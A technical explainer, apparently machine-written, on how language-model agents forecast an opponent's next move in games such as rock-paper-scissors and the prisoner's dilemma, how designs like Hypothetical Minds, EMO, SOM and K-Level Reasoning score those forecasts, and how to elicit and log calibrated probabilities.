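# Predicting another agent's next move with a language model: recording, scoring and acting on the predictions

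## The task: predict what another agent will do, then act

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. Such agents play games, negotiate prices and share work with people or other programs. The result depends partly on what somebody else does, so the agent often writes down a guess about the other side's next move ("it will defect", "they will accept 40") and uses it to choose its own. The agent that makes the guess is called the *predicting agent*, and the other is called the *opponent*, even if it is a partner or teammate. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey that predates language-model agents, traces this use of "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess. Researchers kept the term when they moved on to cooperation.

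Predicting and acting are separate skills. An agent can predict a move correctly but fail to use the prediction, or play well despite a very inaccurate one. Explaining how this happens takes a few terms from game theory, all of which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate.

### Game theory in rock-paper-scissors

A *payoff* is the number a player receives once both sides have moved. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing paper against rock scores 3.

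A *strategy* is a rule for choosing a move in every situation a player could face. One example is "open with rock, then always play whatever would have beaten the other player's last move". A *mixed strategy* picks moves at random with fixed odds, for example rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

The *best response* to a strategy is the move with the highest expected payoff against it, meaning the highest average over many rounds. Against the player just described, who plays rock half the time, paper averages 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 1.25 points a round. Rock averages 0.5 and scissors 0.25, so paper is the best response.

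A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Every move then earns an average of two-thirds of a point with these payoffs, so neither player gains by switching.

The equilibrium also explains why researchers like the game as a test of prediction. Nobody can exploit a player who randomises evenly, but that player earns the same two-thirds of a point against every opponent, even one who always shows rock. To do better, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves and choose moves that beat it.

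An *opponent model* is a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy that can be used to predict its moves. One example is "It plays the move that beats my last one." If the predicting agent just played rock, this model implies that the opponent will play paper next.

### A named move, a set of probabilities, and the hypothesis behind them

People use "the agent's prediction" to mean several different things. A *point prediction* names a single action, such as "it will play paper". A *probability forecast* gives a probability to every action open to the opponent, such as paper 90%, rock 5% and scissors 5%, and these add up to one. The *opponent model* is the hypothesis from which either kind of prediction follows.

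Some of the bots in Wang and colleagues' experiments followed a simple rule, such as beating the other player's previous move, in 90% of rounds. Suppose the remaining 10% splits evenly between the other two moves. A player who has worked out the rule and has just shown rock can forecast paper at 90% and rock and scissors at 5% each. The player can shorten this forecast to "paper", but nobody can recover the probabilities from that word alone. "Paper" could stand for 90% confidence or for 40%, and the difference matters a good deal when a mistake has serious consequences.

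A correct point prediction does not show that the opponent model is right. After the predicting agent plays rock, "it always plays paper" and "it beats my last move" both predict paper, and they predict different moves only after the agent plays something else. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) describes a more harmful case. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any one round by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move. Once both sides had defected for a while, the ten rounds of history in the prompt looked just like a game against an opponent that always defects. The model increasingly took it for one and kept defecting. Its forecast for the next round would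 have been correct under either hypothesis, but it missed that tit-for-tat would have answered cooperation with cooperation.

Many systems record only part of this. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, built a rock-paper-scissors agent that first writes a hypothesis about its opponent in plain English and then fills in two fields, the opponent's predicted next play ("rock") and its own ("paper"). This records an opponent model and a point prediction, but no probability. One of the agent's hypotheses was that the opponent cycled through the three moves "with occasional deviations", but the answer format has no field for how often those deviations occur.

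Predictions stated as probabilities can be checked for calibration, while predictions that only name a move cannot. Suppose that on a hundred occasions an agent says there is a 70% chance the opponent will yield. If the opponent yields on about seventy of them, the agent is *calibrated* at that level. If the opponent yields on only fifty, the agent is overconfident, and anyone relying on its 70% will take risks that aren't worth taking. A single occasion shows very little about calibration, because a 70% forecast allows for the other result three times in ten. Accuracy also depends on telling cases apart, and a forecaster who repeats the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated without doing so. Forecasters therefore grade their work with scoring rules, which are formulas that reward both qualities.

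### The chain from history to payoff

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, write the process as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → action → payoff

The history records what both sides did in each completed round and what the predicting agent earned. The agent uses it to forecast the opponent's next move. The forecast and the payoff rules together determine a best response, though the agent may act differently. Its action and the opponent's then produce a payoff, and the completed round is added to the history before the agent makes its next forecast. If the opponent is learning too, the agent's move changes the behaviour it will later have to predict.

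The chain is a way of organising measurements. Many agents never write a forecast down, and Xie and colleagues do not claim that the steps correspond to anything inside the model. But each link can fail while the others work, and experiments have shown most of these kinds of failure.

Take the link from history to forecast. The agent of Cross and colleagues, running on GPT-4o, did little better than chance against bots whose next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. It even scored below chance against a bot that copied its last move, which it kept misreading as a bot that countered its last move. When the researchers handed it a description of the true strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. So for those six it could act on the right hypothesis and had trouble finding it. (The seventh bot's description ran to 352 words and nine separate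 conditions, and the agent struggled even with that in hand.)

Xie and colleagues found something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in a two-action game of hide-and-seek, where the seeker wins if both players choose the same action and the hider wins if they choose different ones. The opponents were programs that estimated what GPT-5.4 would do next. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions when it had to guess that estimate, and in 96.3% when it was given the true one. The sample is small, with 54 decisions from six matches.

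A model can also fail to act on its forecast. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy. They trained a simple linear readout, or probe, to recover the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activations, then compared the best response to that recovered strategy with what the model had played. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games.

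The probe was trained on the true answers, so it may extract information that the model cannot use. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the information is present when the model chooses, whether or not the model uses it. Another of their results is more relevant to an agent that states its predictions, because the models also fell short of the best response to the estimates they gave in words. This gap between the best response to an agent's own forecast and what the agent does is called the *belief-action gap*. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

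An agent can also act well on a bad forecast. In hide-and-seek, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same action, so an agent's payoff can improve while its probabilities stay wrong. One of the opponents in Das and Dube's study cooperated or defected at random. By the end of its reasoning, the model identified this opponent correctly only about a quarter of the time, yet it put an average probability of 0.87 on the best action. The best reply to a random opponent is to always defect, and the model tended to defect when unsure. It lost points against tit-for-tat because of the same habit.

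Luck also affects the last link, between action and payoff. Paper is the best response to the player who throws rock half the time, but it still loses one round in four. A single payoff is therefore weak evidence about the decision that led to it, and even weaker evidence about the forecast.

For these reasons, a developer cannot tell from a win rate which part of an agent to repair. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores two of the links separately in a set of card, dice and board games. The first measure is how far the agent's stated belief is from the belief that would be correct under equilibrium play. The second is whether the agent's action is a best response to its stated belief, even if that belief is wrong. The second measure needs some care because an agent can choose a best response by accident. A random action is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game,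 but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. A score of 50% would therefore be no better than chance in Kuhn poker but well above chance in Liar's Dice.

### The Press/Hold game

In rock-paper-scissors, every move can lose, and the possible loss is the same for each. In many real decisions, the risks are more uneven. A game with two actions for each player shows this difference.

The predicting agent chooses Press or Hold. The opponent either yields or resists, and the agent has to choose before it knows which. The agent's payoffs are:

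| | Opponent yields | Opponent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Press | +4 | −10 |
| Hold | +1 | +1 |

For example, an agent at the end of a negotiation might choose between Hold and Press. Hold accepts the deal on the table. Press demands one more concession, which gains something extra if the opponent gives way and loses the deal if it does not. The rules do not state what the opponent earns, so the agent cannot work out the opponent's move from its interests and has to rely on a forecast.

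### From counting moves to describing opponents

Opponent modelling is about as old as game theory. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move, treats those frequencies as a fixed mixed strategy and plays the best response to it. Chess programs mostly assumed a flawless opponent instead. But as Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers noticed that real players have biases and limited time to think, and that a program that accounted for these limits could do better than one that assumed perfect play.

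In other fields, prediction is difficult for different reasons. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards. A negotiating program has to learn from the other side's offers what that side values, and a robot soccer player has to infer a teammate's or rival's decision to pass from the movement of the ball. Researchers have also studied agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met.

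Older methods had to trade speed against generality. A program that learned an opponent's behaviour from scratch might need many observations before its predictions were useful. The faster alternative was to start with a list of complete candidate strategies, called types in this literature, and give each a probability. After each observed move, the program shifted probability towards the types that made that move more likely. A few observations can be enough if the list includes the true strategy or something close to it. Otherwise the predictions can be wrong, and the error won't show in the probabilities, which only compare the listed types with one another.

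With a language model, nobody has to write the list in advance. The model can read a few rounds and propose a hypothesis in ordinary English, including one that no programmer had thought of. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that forms such hypotheses within a single episode of play, while the reinforcement-learning programs they compared it with had trained on more than a billion steps. The hypothesis can also be a simulation instead of a written description. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model reads the earlier rounds of a negotiation and then plays the part of the opponent. This method applies fictitious play to conversation and keeps its assumption that the opponent's behaviour does not change.

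*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) is a slightly earlier example of asking a model to predict before it acts. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option when its partner alternated between the two options, and prompting a model to predict its partner's move improved coordination.

Newer models pick up simple patterns quickly. Wang and colleagues used existing data from people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against bots, and had language models play the same bots under matching conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, both released in 2025, reached a near-optimal win rate in fewer rounds than the people had. Against the most complex of the rule-following bots, both people and models did about as well as random play.

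## How language-model agents arrive at a prediction

A language model can predict another agent's next move without any added components. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of text before they answer, often do so unprompted. In the prisoner's dilemma games that Das and Dube studied, the model's final move correlated with its belief about the opponent and with how early in the reasoning that belief settled.

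Designers who want more control write a program around the model. The program determines which questions to ask the model, which answers to store and which answers to use when choosing a move. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Cross and colleagues built in 2024, is worth examining in detail because its prompts, scoring rule and settings are public.

### Hypothetical Minds, step by step

The agent plays in Melting Pot, a benchmark of small grid worlds for several players. In one of these worlds, Running With Scissors, players walk around collecting coloured resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors. When one player fires a beam at another, the two duel, and the mix of resources each has collected determines the payoff. After every duel, the agent works through five steps:

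1. It works out what the opponent played. It never sees the opponent's resources, so the language model infers them from the agent's own resources and its reward.
2. It scores its stored hypotheses, up to five of them. Each one had produced a prediction before the duel. A correct prediction earns a reward of +c and a wrong one −c, with c set to 1.
3. The language model reads the history of duels and writes a new hypothesis in English, for example that the opponent always plays scissors. The prompt also shows it the best earlier hypotheses, provided their score is above zero, so that it can repeat or refine them.
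4. The language model predicts the opponent's next play from each hypothesis separately.
5. The agent picks one hypothesis and plays the counter to what that hypothesis predicts.

The score of a hypothesis is its value, V. After each duel the agent updates it with the reward r, which is +1 or −1:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α, 0.3 by default, sets how far V moves towards the latest result. The formula comes from a 1972 model of how animals learn by conditioning. A hypothesis counts as validated once its V passes 0.7. The agent then bases its plan on the validated hypothesis with the highest V and stops writing new hypotheses. If none has been validated, it bases its plan on the newest hypothesis, even if an older one has a higher V.

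### What the score measures

One of the agent's prompts gives the starting value of V as 0. From there, four correct predictions, a miss and three more correct predictions produce these values:

| Prediction | (start) | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A new hypothesis therefore needs four correct predictions in a row to be validated. (Cross and colleagues' 2025 paper on rock-paper-scissors gives the number as three, but three only bring V to 0.66.) A single miss then removes the validated status, however good the record, because V cannot exceed 1 and a miss lowers a value of 1 to 0.4. Against a bot that breaks its own rule in one round out of ten, even a hypothesis that describes the rule perfectly will lose its validated status about every tenth round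 and need two or three more hits to regain it. In the meantime, the agent goes back to its newest hypothesis. The old one still has a value above zero, so it appears in the language model's prompt and the model can propose it again.

Over a long game, V fluctuates around the average reward. If a hypothesis predicts correctly with probability q, that average is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so the threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a hit rate of 85%. The fluctuations are large because the two latest results carry just over half the weight in V.

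V runs from −1 to 1, and the values of competing hypotheses do not sum to a fixed total, so V is not a probability. The agent does not store a probability forecast anywhere else either. In Running With Scissors, its prediction is a small table of how many of each resource the opponent will carry, such as rock 5, paper 1, scissors 1. Because these are counts, the 5 does not mean that rock has a five-in-seven chance.

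Cross and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the agent selects the most probable hypothesis given what it has seen. The approximation is loose because the procedure scores only a hypothesis's best guess, whereas a true Bayesian calculation would reward it for getting the frequencies of the opponent's moves right. The procedure therefore favours hypotheses that describe a predictable opponent. If an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, a hypothesis that describes this exactly is scored on its best guess, rock, which is right 60% of the time. Its V averages 0.2, so it passes the threshold only during lucky runs.

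The rule can also validate a hypothesis by luck. Against an opponent that chooses evenly at random among three actions, a given hypothesis has a 1 in 81 chance of getting its first four predictions right. With five hypotheses whose predictions are unrelated, the chance that at least one does so is about 6%. A long game gives each hypothesis many more chances, since six correct predictions in a row lift V above 0.7 from any starting point. In rock-paper-scissors, the mistake does no harm against such an opponent. In the Press/Hold game, an agent that wrongly believes its opponent yields could lose 10 points. The chance of four correct predictions at the start is also higher there, at 1 in 16 against an opponent that chooses evenly at random, because the opponent has only two actions.

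Once a hypothesis is validated, the agent predicts from that one alone and stops updating the values of the others. This saves money by cutting the number of calls to the language model from eight per duel to two. But another hypothesis that would have predicted equally well can't gain value until the validated one loses its status. With the default settings, that won't take long unless the validated hypothesis is nearly always right.

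### Tests and ablations

Cross and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4 in 30 scenarios across four Melting Pot environments. Each scenario paired the agent with a different kind of opponent or partner. They compared the agent with other language-model agents and with programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, Hypothetical Minds had the highest average reward in all nine scenarios. It led by a wide margin against simple opponents. For example, it earned 63.8 against one that always played scissors, while the next best agent earned 31.0. Its lead was narrow against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous play, where it earned 23.2 and an agent that plans ahead without forming hypotheses earned 21.1. Hypothetical Minds also did best in six of eight scenarios in an eight-player version, and in all three scenarios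 of a cooking game where it had to divide the work with partners of varying skill.

The exception was the prisoner's dilemma, where a reinforcement-learning program called OPRE earned more overall than Hypothetical Minds, although Hypothetical Minds was the best language-model agent in five of ten scenarios. Cross and colleagues think OPRE collected resources more efficiently, while their agent often crossed the map for resources it could have found nearby. A fixed rule such as "always defect" can also do well in this game without any insight into the opponent. Each average comes from only five episodes.

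The ablations, which removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed, are more informative. Keeping at least one hypothesis from earlier duels improved performance the most. Without stored hypotheses, the agent has to come up with the right one again after every duel, which GPT-4 did inconsistently. Storing more than three helped little further. The exact learning rate and threshold made little difference in tests with Llama 3.

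One variant proposed strategies for its own play without making predictions about the opponent. It scored each strategy by the reward it earned, or by the language model's estimate of what it would have earned. The variant did very well against opponents that adapt but struggled against fixed ones, including the bot that always played rock.

The same agent showed a similar pattern in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, without the grid world. Cross and colleagues found a large gain from storing one old hypothesis and almost none from storing up to nine. They also made the language model's output more random, hoping for more varied hypotheses, but this lowered the win rate against every bot the agent had been beating.

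In another experiment, the researchers tested the scoring rule separately from the agent's ability to come up with hypotheses. They gave the agent a list of all seven bots' strategies and let it work out which one it was facing. It did nearly as well as when they told it which one, so the crude scoring rule can find the right hypothesis on a list of seven. A hint helped the agent come up with the right hypothesis itself. When the researchers prompted it to check whether the opponent's moves depended on the previous win, loss or tie, its win rates against the two bots of that kind rose from near chance to 67% and 72%.

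Researchers have since revised the agent under the name Reflective Hypothetical Mind.

### Asking for the next move directly

Another design, which takes much less computation, asks the model for the opponent's next move in a fixed format that a program can read. In *EpiAgent* (2026), the model first chooses its own action. It then receives the state of the game, that action and its latest written belief about the opponent, and must return only the opponent's most likely reply, without a second candidate or a degree of confidence.

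The format can also hold a full forecast. Sobotka and colleagues gave their models the payoffs and history of a two-action game and asked for one line listing each of the opponent's actions with its probability. This takes about as much compute as asking for a single move, but the probabilities may not be accurate.

How an agent uses its answer can matter as much as the answer's format. In one prompt, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) inserts the option the model has predicted into a second question. The model must assume that the other player will choose this option, imagine the result of each of its own actions and pick the better one. In the Press/Hold game, an agent that had predicted "yields" would compare +4 for Press with +1 for Hold. It would ignore the possible loss of 10, however unsure it was about its prediction.

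The same paper has another method, PS-BR, that keeps some of the uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. In each round, it draws one strategy for the opponent and simulates play against it to choose an action. One version draws from a fixed menu of strategies, weighted by how well each fits the opponent's past moves. The method therefore uses a less likely strategy in some rounds, but each round's action still depends on a single strategy.

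An agent can also keep several weighted hypotheses in plain text. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) does this for characters in a conversation. Each character keeps lists of what the other may believe, want and intend, with a percentage next to every item. After an exchange, the language model can add items, raise or lower their percentages and delete any that reach zero, while keeping each list's total at 100%. These percentages are the model's estimates, whereas V in Hypothetical Minds depends on a record of correct and incorrect predictions. They apply to beliefs, desires and intentions, so the agent would need another step to get a probability for the other character's next action.

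Some researchers feed the language model's hidden states (its internal activations) into a separate predictor built for tabular data, instead of using the model's written answer.

### Modelling what lies behind the move

In games with hidden roles, the useful prediction is often another player's role. *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Zhang and Lu, 2025) presents EMO, a system for such games, including Who is the Undercover. In this game, four of the five players get the same word, such as "manga", and the fifth gets a similar word, such as "animation". Nobody knows at first which group they belong to. The players take turns describing their word and then vote on who has the different word.

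EMO models each opponent separately, using the same language model with a different prompt and history for each. Each opponent model guesses its player's role and up to three possible cards, for example "regular: manga, comic, graphic novel". It then criticises the guess using the player's latest description and revises it, perhaps dropping "graphic novel". Another prompt, called the central validator, then compares the guesses for all the players. If two players are labelled undercover, which the rules do not allow, the validator sends back comments and the opponent models revise their guesses again. The agent receives a summary of the result before it speaks or votes.

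The candidate cards are somewhat like rival hypotheses, but they have no weights, and the agent gets no explicit prediction of what anyone will do next. The language model writes the feedback too, as text, so nothing in the system counts how often a guess was right.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a separate model for each opponent improved play by comparing EMO with a version that used one model for all opponents. They combined each version with five reasoning methods and had the agent play both roles. EMO's win rate was 1 to 13 percentage points higher in nine of the ten comparisons and 6 points lower in the other. Each win rate comes from 100 games, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to about 7 points, and most of the gaps are no larger than that. The added computation is easier to measure. With the simplest reasoning method, the agent made 1,031 requests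 to the language model without any opponent model, 2,220 with a shared one and 5,391 with EMO.

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the opponent's next action and builds an explicit causal graph of what leads to that action. The graph is a set of factors joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. At the start, an arrow runs directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each of the opponent's moves, the language model writes an explanation of it, and a second call turns the explanation into a chain such as "my move → opponent's adjustment → opponent's action". If the middle factor is new, SOM adds it to the graph. Otherwise, SOM adds one to the factor's count. SOM drops factors with low counts.

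To make a prediction, the language model follows the arrows, filling in one factor at a time, until it predicts a single action for the opponent. At each step, it can consult similar steps from earlier rounds, which SOM stores only when the final prediction was correct.

The counts record how often the language model has offered an explanation, not how often the explanation led to a correct prediction, so repeating a plausible but wrong explanation would strengthen it. SOM stores examples only from correct predictions, but when a prediction is correct by luck, SOM also saves any mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Because SOM discards the failures, the stored examples cannot be used to measure how often it is right. Cao and colleagues note that they have not verified that the graphs represent the causes of the opponent's behaviour.

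Still, the structure seems to help. Cao and colleagues tested SOM on a game in which players choose a number from 1 to 100 and the one closest to 80% of the average wins. Without SOM, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 43.0%, and it won 4% of the time. The simple starting graph cut the error to 30.4% and raised the win rate to 19%. Adding the intermediate factors cut the error only a little further, to 27.1%, but raised the win rate to 51%. A small gain in accuracy can have this effect because only the closest guess wins. The complete system had an error of 25.3% and won 61% of the time.

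### Simulating the opponent's own reasoning

The opponent may be trying to predict the agent too. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the language model take the opponent's place. At level 1, the model reads the game and its history and simply chooses an action. At level 2, the program first runs a separate level-1 session for each opponent, using that opponent's history. It then gives the model the resulting actions as predictions and asks it to choose its own. At level 3, the simulated opponents are themselves at level 2, so they have already predicted what everyone else will do.

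In the guessing game, for example, GPT-4 chose 47 on average in the first round when asked directly for a number. If everyone else does the same, the best choice is about 80% of that, or 38, which is what the model chose on average at level 2. At level 3 it chose 33.

Level 2 also worked better than asking for a prediction and a decision in the same reply. It won 65% of rounds in the guessing game, against 40% for the single reply. In an auction game in which players bid for water to survive ten days, agents using Level 2 lasted an average of 9.0 rounds, against 6.2 for the single reply. Agents that reasoned step by step without being explicitly asked for a prediction lasted 7.4 rounds, so asking for a prediction in the same reply as the decision can make play worse.

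Adding a level of reasoning does not always improve the win rate. In the guessing game, going from level 2 to level 3 lowered it from 82% to 77% against opponents that were prompted directly, and raised it from 52% to 60% against level-2 opponents. The samples are small, at ten games each, but the results fit the theory that an agent should think exactly one level further than its opponent. The method cannot determine the opponent's level, and the designer sets a fixed depth in advance.

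Zhang and colleagues use probabilities in their theoretical analysis, where the prediction is an average over the opponent's possible strategies, weighted by how well each fits the opponent's history. Their program runs each simulation only once and treats the answer as what the opponent will do. Since the researchers left some randomness in the model's output, a second run might give a different answer. Repeating the simulation many times would show how often the language model produces each action, but the opponent might not choose actions with the same frequencies.

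### What each design passes on

Most of these systems discard the probabilities by design, because the prompt requests one action or the program keeps one answer.

| Design | Output | Is there a probability for each possible action? | Does it keep rival hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical Minds | One predicted play from each active hypothesis | No, V scores recent accuracy | Yes, up to five, but it stops testing the others once one is validated |
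| Structured reply naming a move | The opponent's most likely move | No | No, only the latest written belief |
| Structured reply with probabilities | The opponent's mixed strategy | Yes | No |
| PS-BR with a weighted menu | One sampled strategy per round | No, but the weights affect how often it draws each strategy | Yes, in the menu |
| Weighted lists of beliefs and intentions | Possible beliefs, desires and intentions | No, the percentages apply to the listed items | Yes |
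| EMO | A role and up to three possible cards per opponent | No | Partly, as candidate cards without weights |
| SOM | One predicted action | No | No, it keeps one graph and drops factors with low counts |
| K-Level Reasoning | One predicted action per opponent | No | No, it assumes a fixed depth of reasoning |

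## Eliciting and recording a prediction so that it can be scored

Most of the designs above pass along a single named action as the prediction. Counting how many of these predictions came true is an informative way to grade them only if the prompt made clear what kind of prediction to give.

### What a named action can and cannot show

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of a volatile daily asset price. A statistician knows the process behind the price and predicts its true average each day. An optimist predicts 5 every day, and a pessimist predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician does best on squared error. But the pessimist narrowly does best on absolute error, averaging 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and easily does best on percentage error. The optimist does best on error relative to the forecast.

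The scores conflict because each depends on a different feature of the forecaster's probability distribution. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean and expected absolute error by reporting the median. The simulated price is usually low and occasionally very high, so its median is less than half its mean, and the statistician's averages score badly on absolute error. Gneiting concludes that a point forecast can be judged only if the forecaster knew in advance which score would apply or which feature to report.

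When the opponent has only a few possible actions, the natural prediction to ask for is the most likely one. Right/wrong scoring suits this because an agent has the best chance of being right if it names the action it thinks most likely. The prompt should still ask for the most likely action explicitly. Suppose an agent in the Press/Hold game thinks its opponent is 60% likely to yield. If it is only told to "predict", it might answer "resists", because wrongly expecting the opponent to yield could lose it 10 points. That answer is reasonable as a warning, but it is a bad forecast under right/wrong scoring.

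Right/wrong scoring also gives 40% and 99% confidence in the same action the same score, because only the named action is recorded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes/no questions, because it gives a forecaster no reason to report honest probabilities. In the Press/Hold game, "It will yield" is the correct point prediction both for an opponent that yields 90% of the time and for one that yields 60% of the time, but Press gains 2.6 points on average against the first and loses 1.6 against the second.

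It is therefore better to ask for a probability for every action, because a program can work out the most likely action from the full forecast.

### Three ways to get a probability

A developer can ask the model to state a probability, read the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. The first two methods need one run of the model, while repeated sampling needs one run per sample (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

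It is easy to get a language model to state its confidence as a number, but that number is hard to trust. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave factual and mathematical questions to five small Qwen2.5 models and measured their confidence in three formats. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

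Of the 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the pass-or-answer rules, answering scores better than passing on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, but newer and larger models also give too many extreme answers. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a hypothesis was before and after they read a new sentence. The 15 configurations included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In every configuration, asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them, instead of asking for one number, reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But the averaged estimates sometimes responded less to the new sentence, by up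 to 13.7 points.

Asking for a full distribution is a simpler remedy. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model asked for one number can concentrate on the answer it already prefers. If the probabilities have to sum to 1, the model must lower the probability of that answer to give any to the others.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A developer with access to these probabilities can compare the one for "yields" with the one for "resists", without relying on what the model writes about its confidence. However, token probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt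 that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token scores or stated confidence looked better calibrated. When a reasoning model ends its reasoning with "so it will yield", the token "yields" is almost certain to come next, however much doubt the reasoning contained.

Repeated sampling did best in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. Its *resolution*, or ability to separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, was about twice that of stated confidence. It was less well calibrated but had the better overall accuracy score. Stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because it stayed near the models' average success rate.

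This result does not apply directly to predicting opponents. A model that keeps giving the same answer to a factual question probably knows it, because there is only one right answer, but an opponent may choose at random. If a model has correctly worked out that its opponent plays rock 60% of the time and is asked ten times for the most likely move, it should answer "rock" every time, and the count would suggest 100%. To get a forecast from the count, the developer would have to ask the model to choose moves with the same frequencies as the opponent. Even then, ten samples can only give multiples of 10%, and a move's absence from all ten is not good evidence that its chance is zero.

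Bets are another possible signal of a model's confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and let them stake up to 100,000 units of play money on each prediction. Predictions with stakes of at least 40,000 were right 168 times out of 170, and those with stakes of 1,000 or less were right 74% of the time. The stakes ranked the predictions well, but a developer would need a record of past bets to convert them into probabilities.

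Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show which method is best for predicting moves. A sensible default is to ask for a full distribution every round, using the same prompt, and to run repeated sampling on some rounds for comparison. If the developer changes the wording, they should score forecasts from before and after the change separately.

### Before, with or after the choice of action

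A model's later text depends on everything already in its context, so whichever comes first, the forecast or the action, can influence the other.

Asking an agent to predict before it acts can change what it does. This is intended if the agent is supposed to use its predictions, but the results then describe an agent that has to predict, which may play differently from one that doesn't. Asking for predictions helped GPT-4 coordinate with a partner that alternated, but in Zhang and colleagues' auction game, asking for a prediction and a decision in the same reply made play worse.

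If an agent chooses its action before making its forecast, the forecast can become a justification for the action. An agent that has just chosen Press has that choice in its context, which gives it a reason to expect the opponent to yield. In a study that did not involve games, Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence favoured their own wrong answers and barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A similar bias in a game would make forecasts agree with actions too often, so the belief-action gap would look smaller than it is.

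Putting both in one reply does not solve this, because one still comes first. Asking the model to name a move and then state its confidence has a similar weakness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research that found models compute their confidence while generating an answer and retrieve it when asked. So the model may report the confidence it computed while naming the move, without reconsidering the alternatives.

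The cleanest arrangement is to ask for the forecast in a separate call and save it before asking for the action. To measure how much the forecast question changes play, the developer can leave it out of a random share of rounds and compare the actions in rounds with and without it.

### A record for each forecast

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, compares the rules for settling a question to a legal contract. Forecasters need to know what counts as "yes" before they commit to a probability. Predictions about an opponent's next move need equally clear rules, so the record should contain everything except the agent's action and the outcome before the opponent moves.

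Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of the Press/Hold game, in which both sides choose at the same time and then see each other's choice. The agent has two opponent models, which started with equal weight. Model A is that the opponent yields 80% of the time. Model B is the same, except that right after a Press the opponent yields only 40% of the time. The record for round 7 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
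|---|---|
| Forecast number | Game 212, round 7, forecast 1 |
| Time | Forecast saved at 14:05:07.3, opponent's move received at 14:05:09.9 |
| History visible | Hold/yields, Press/yields, Hold/yields, Press/yields, Hold/resists, Press/yields |
| Possible actions | Yields, resists |
| Full forecast | Yields 56%, resists 44% |
| Leading opponent model | B, weight 60% |
| Rival models | A, weight 40% |
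| Method | Average of the two models' probabilities by weight, before the choice of action |
| Model and prompt | Checkpoint 3f9a, temperature 0.7, forecast prompt version 3 |
| Resolution rule | The move the game server logs for round 7, with a timeout counted as "resists" |
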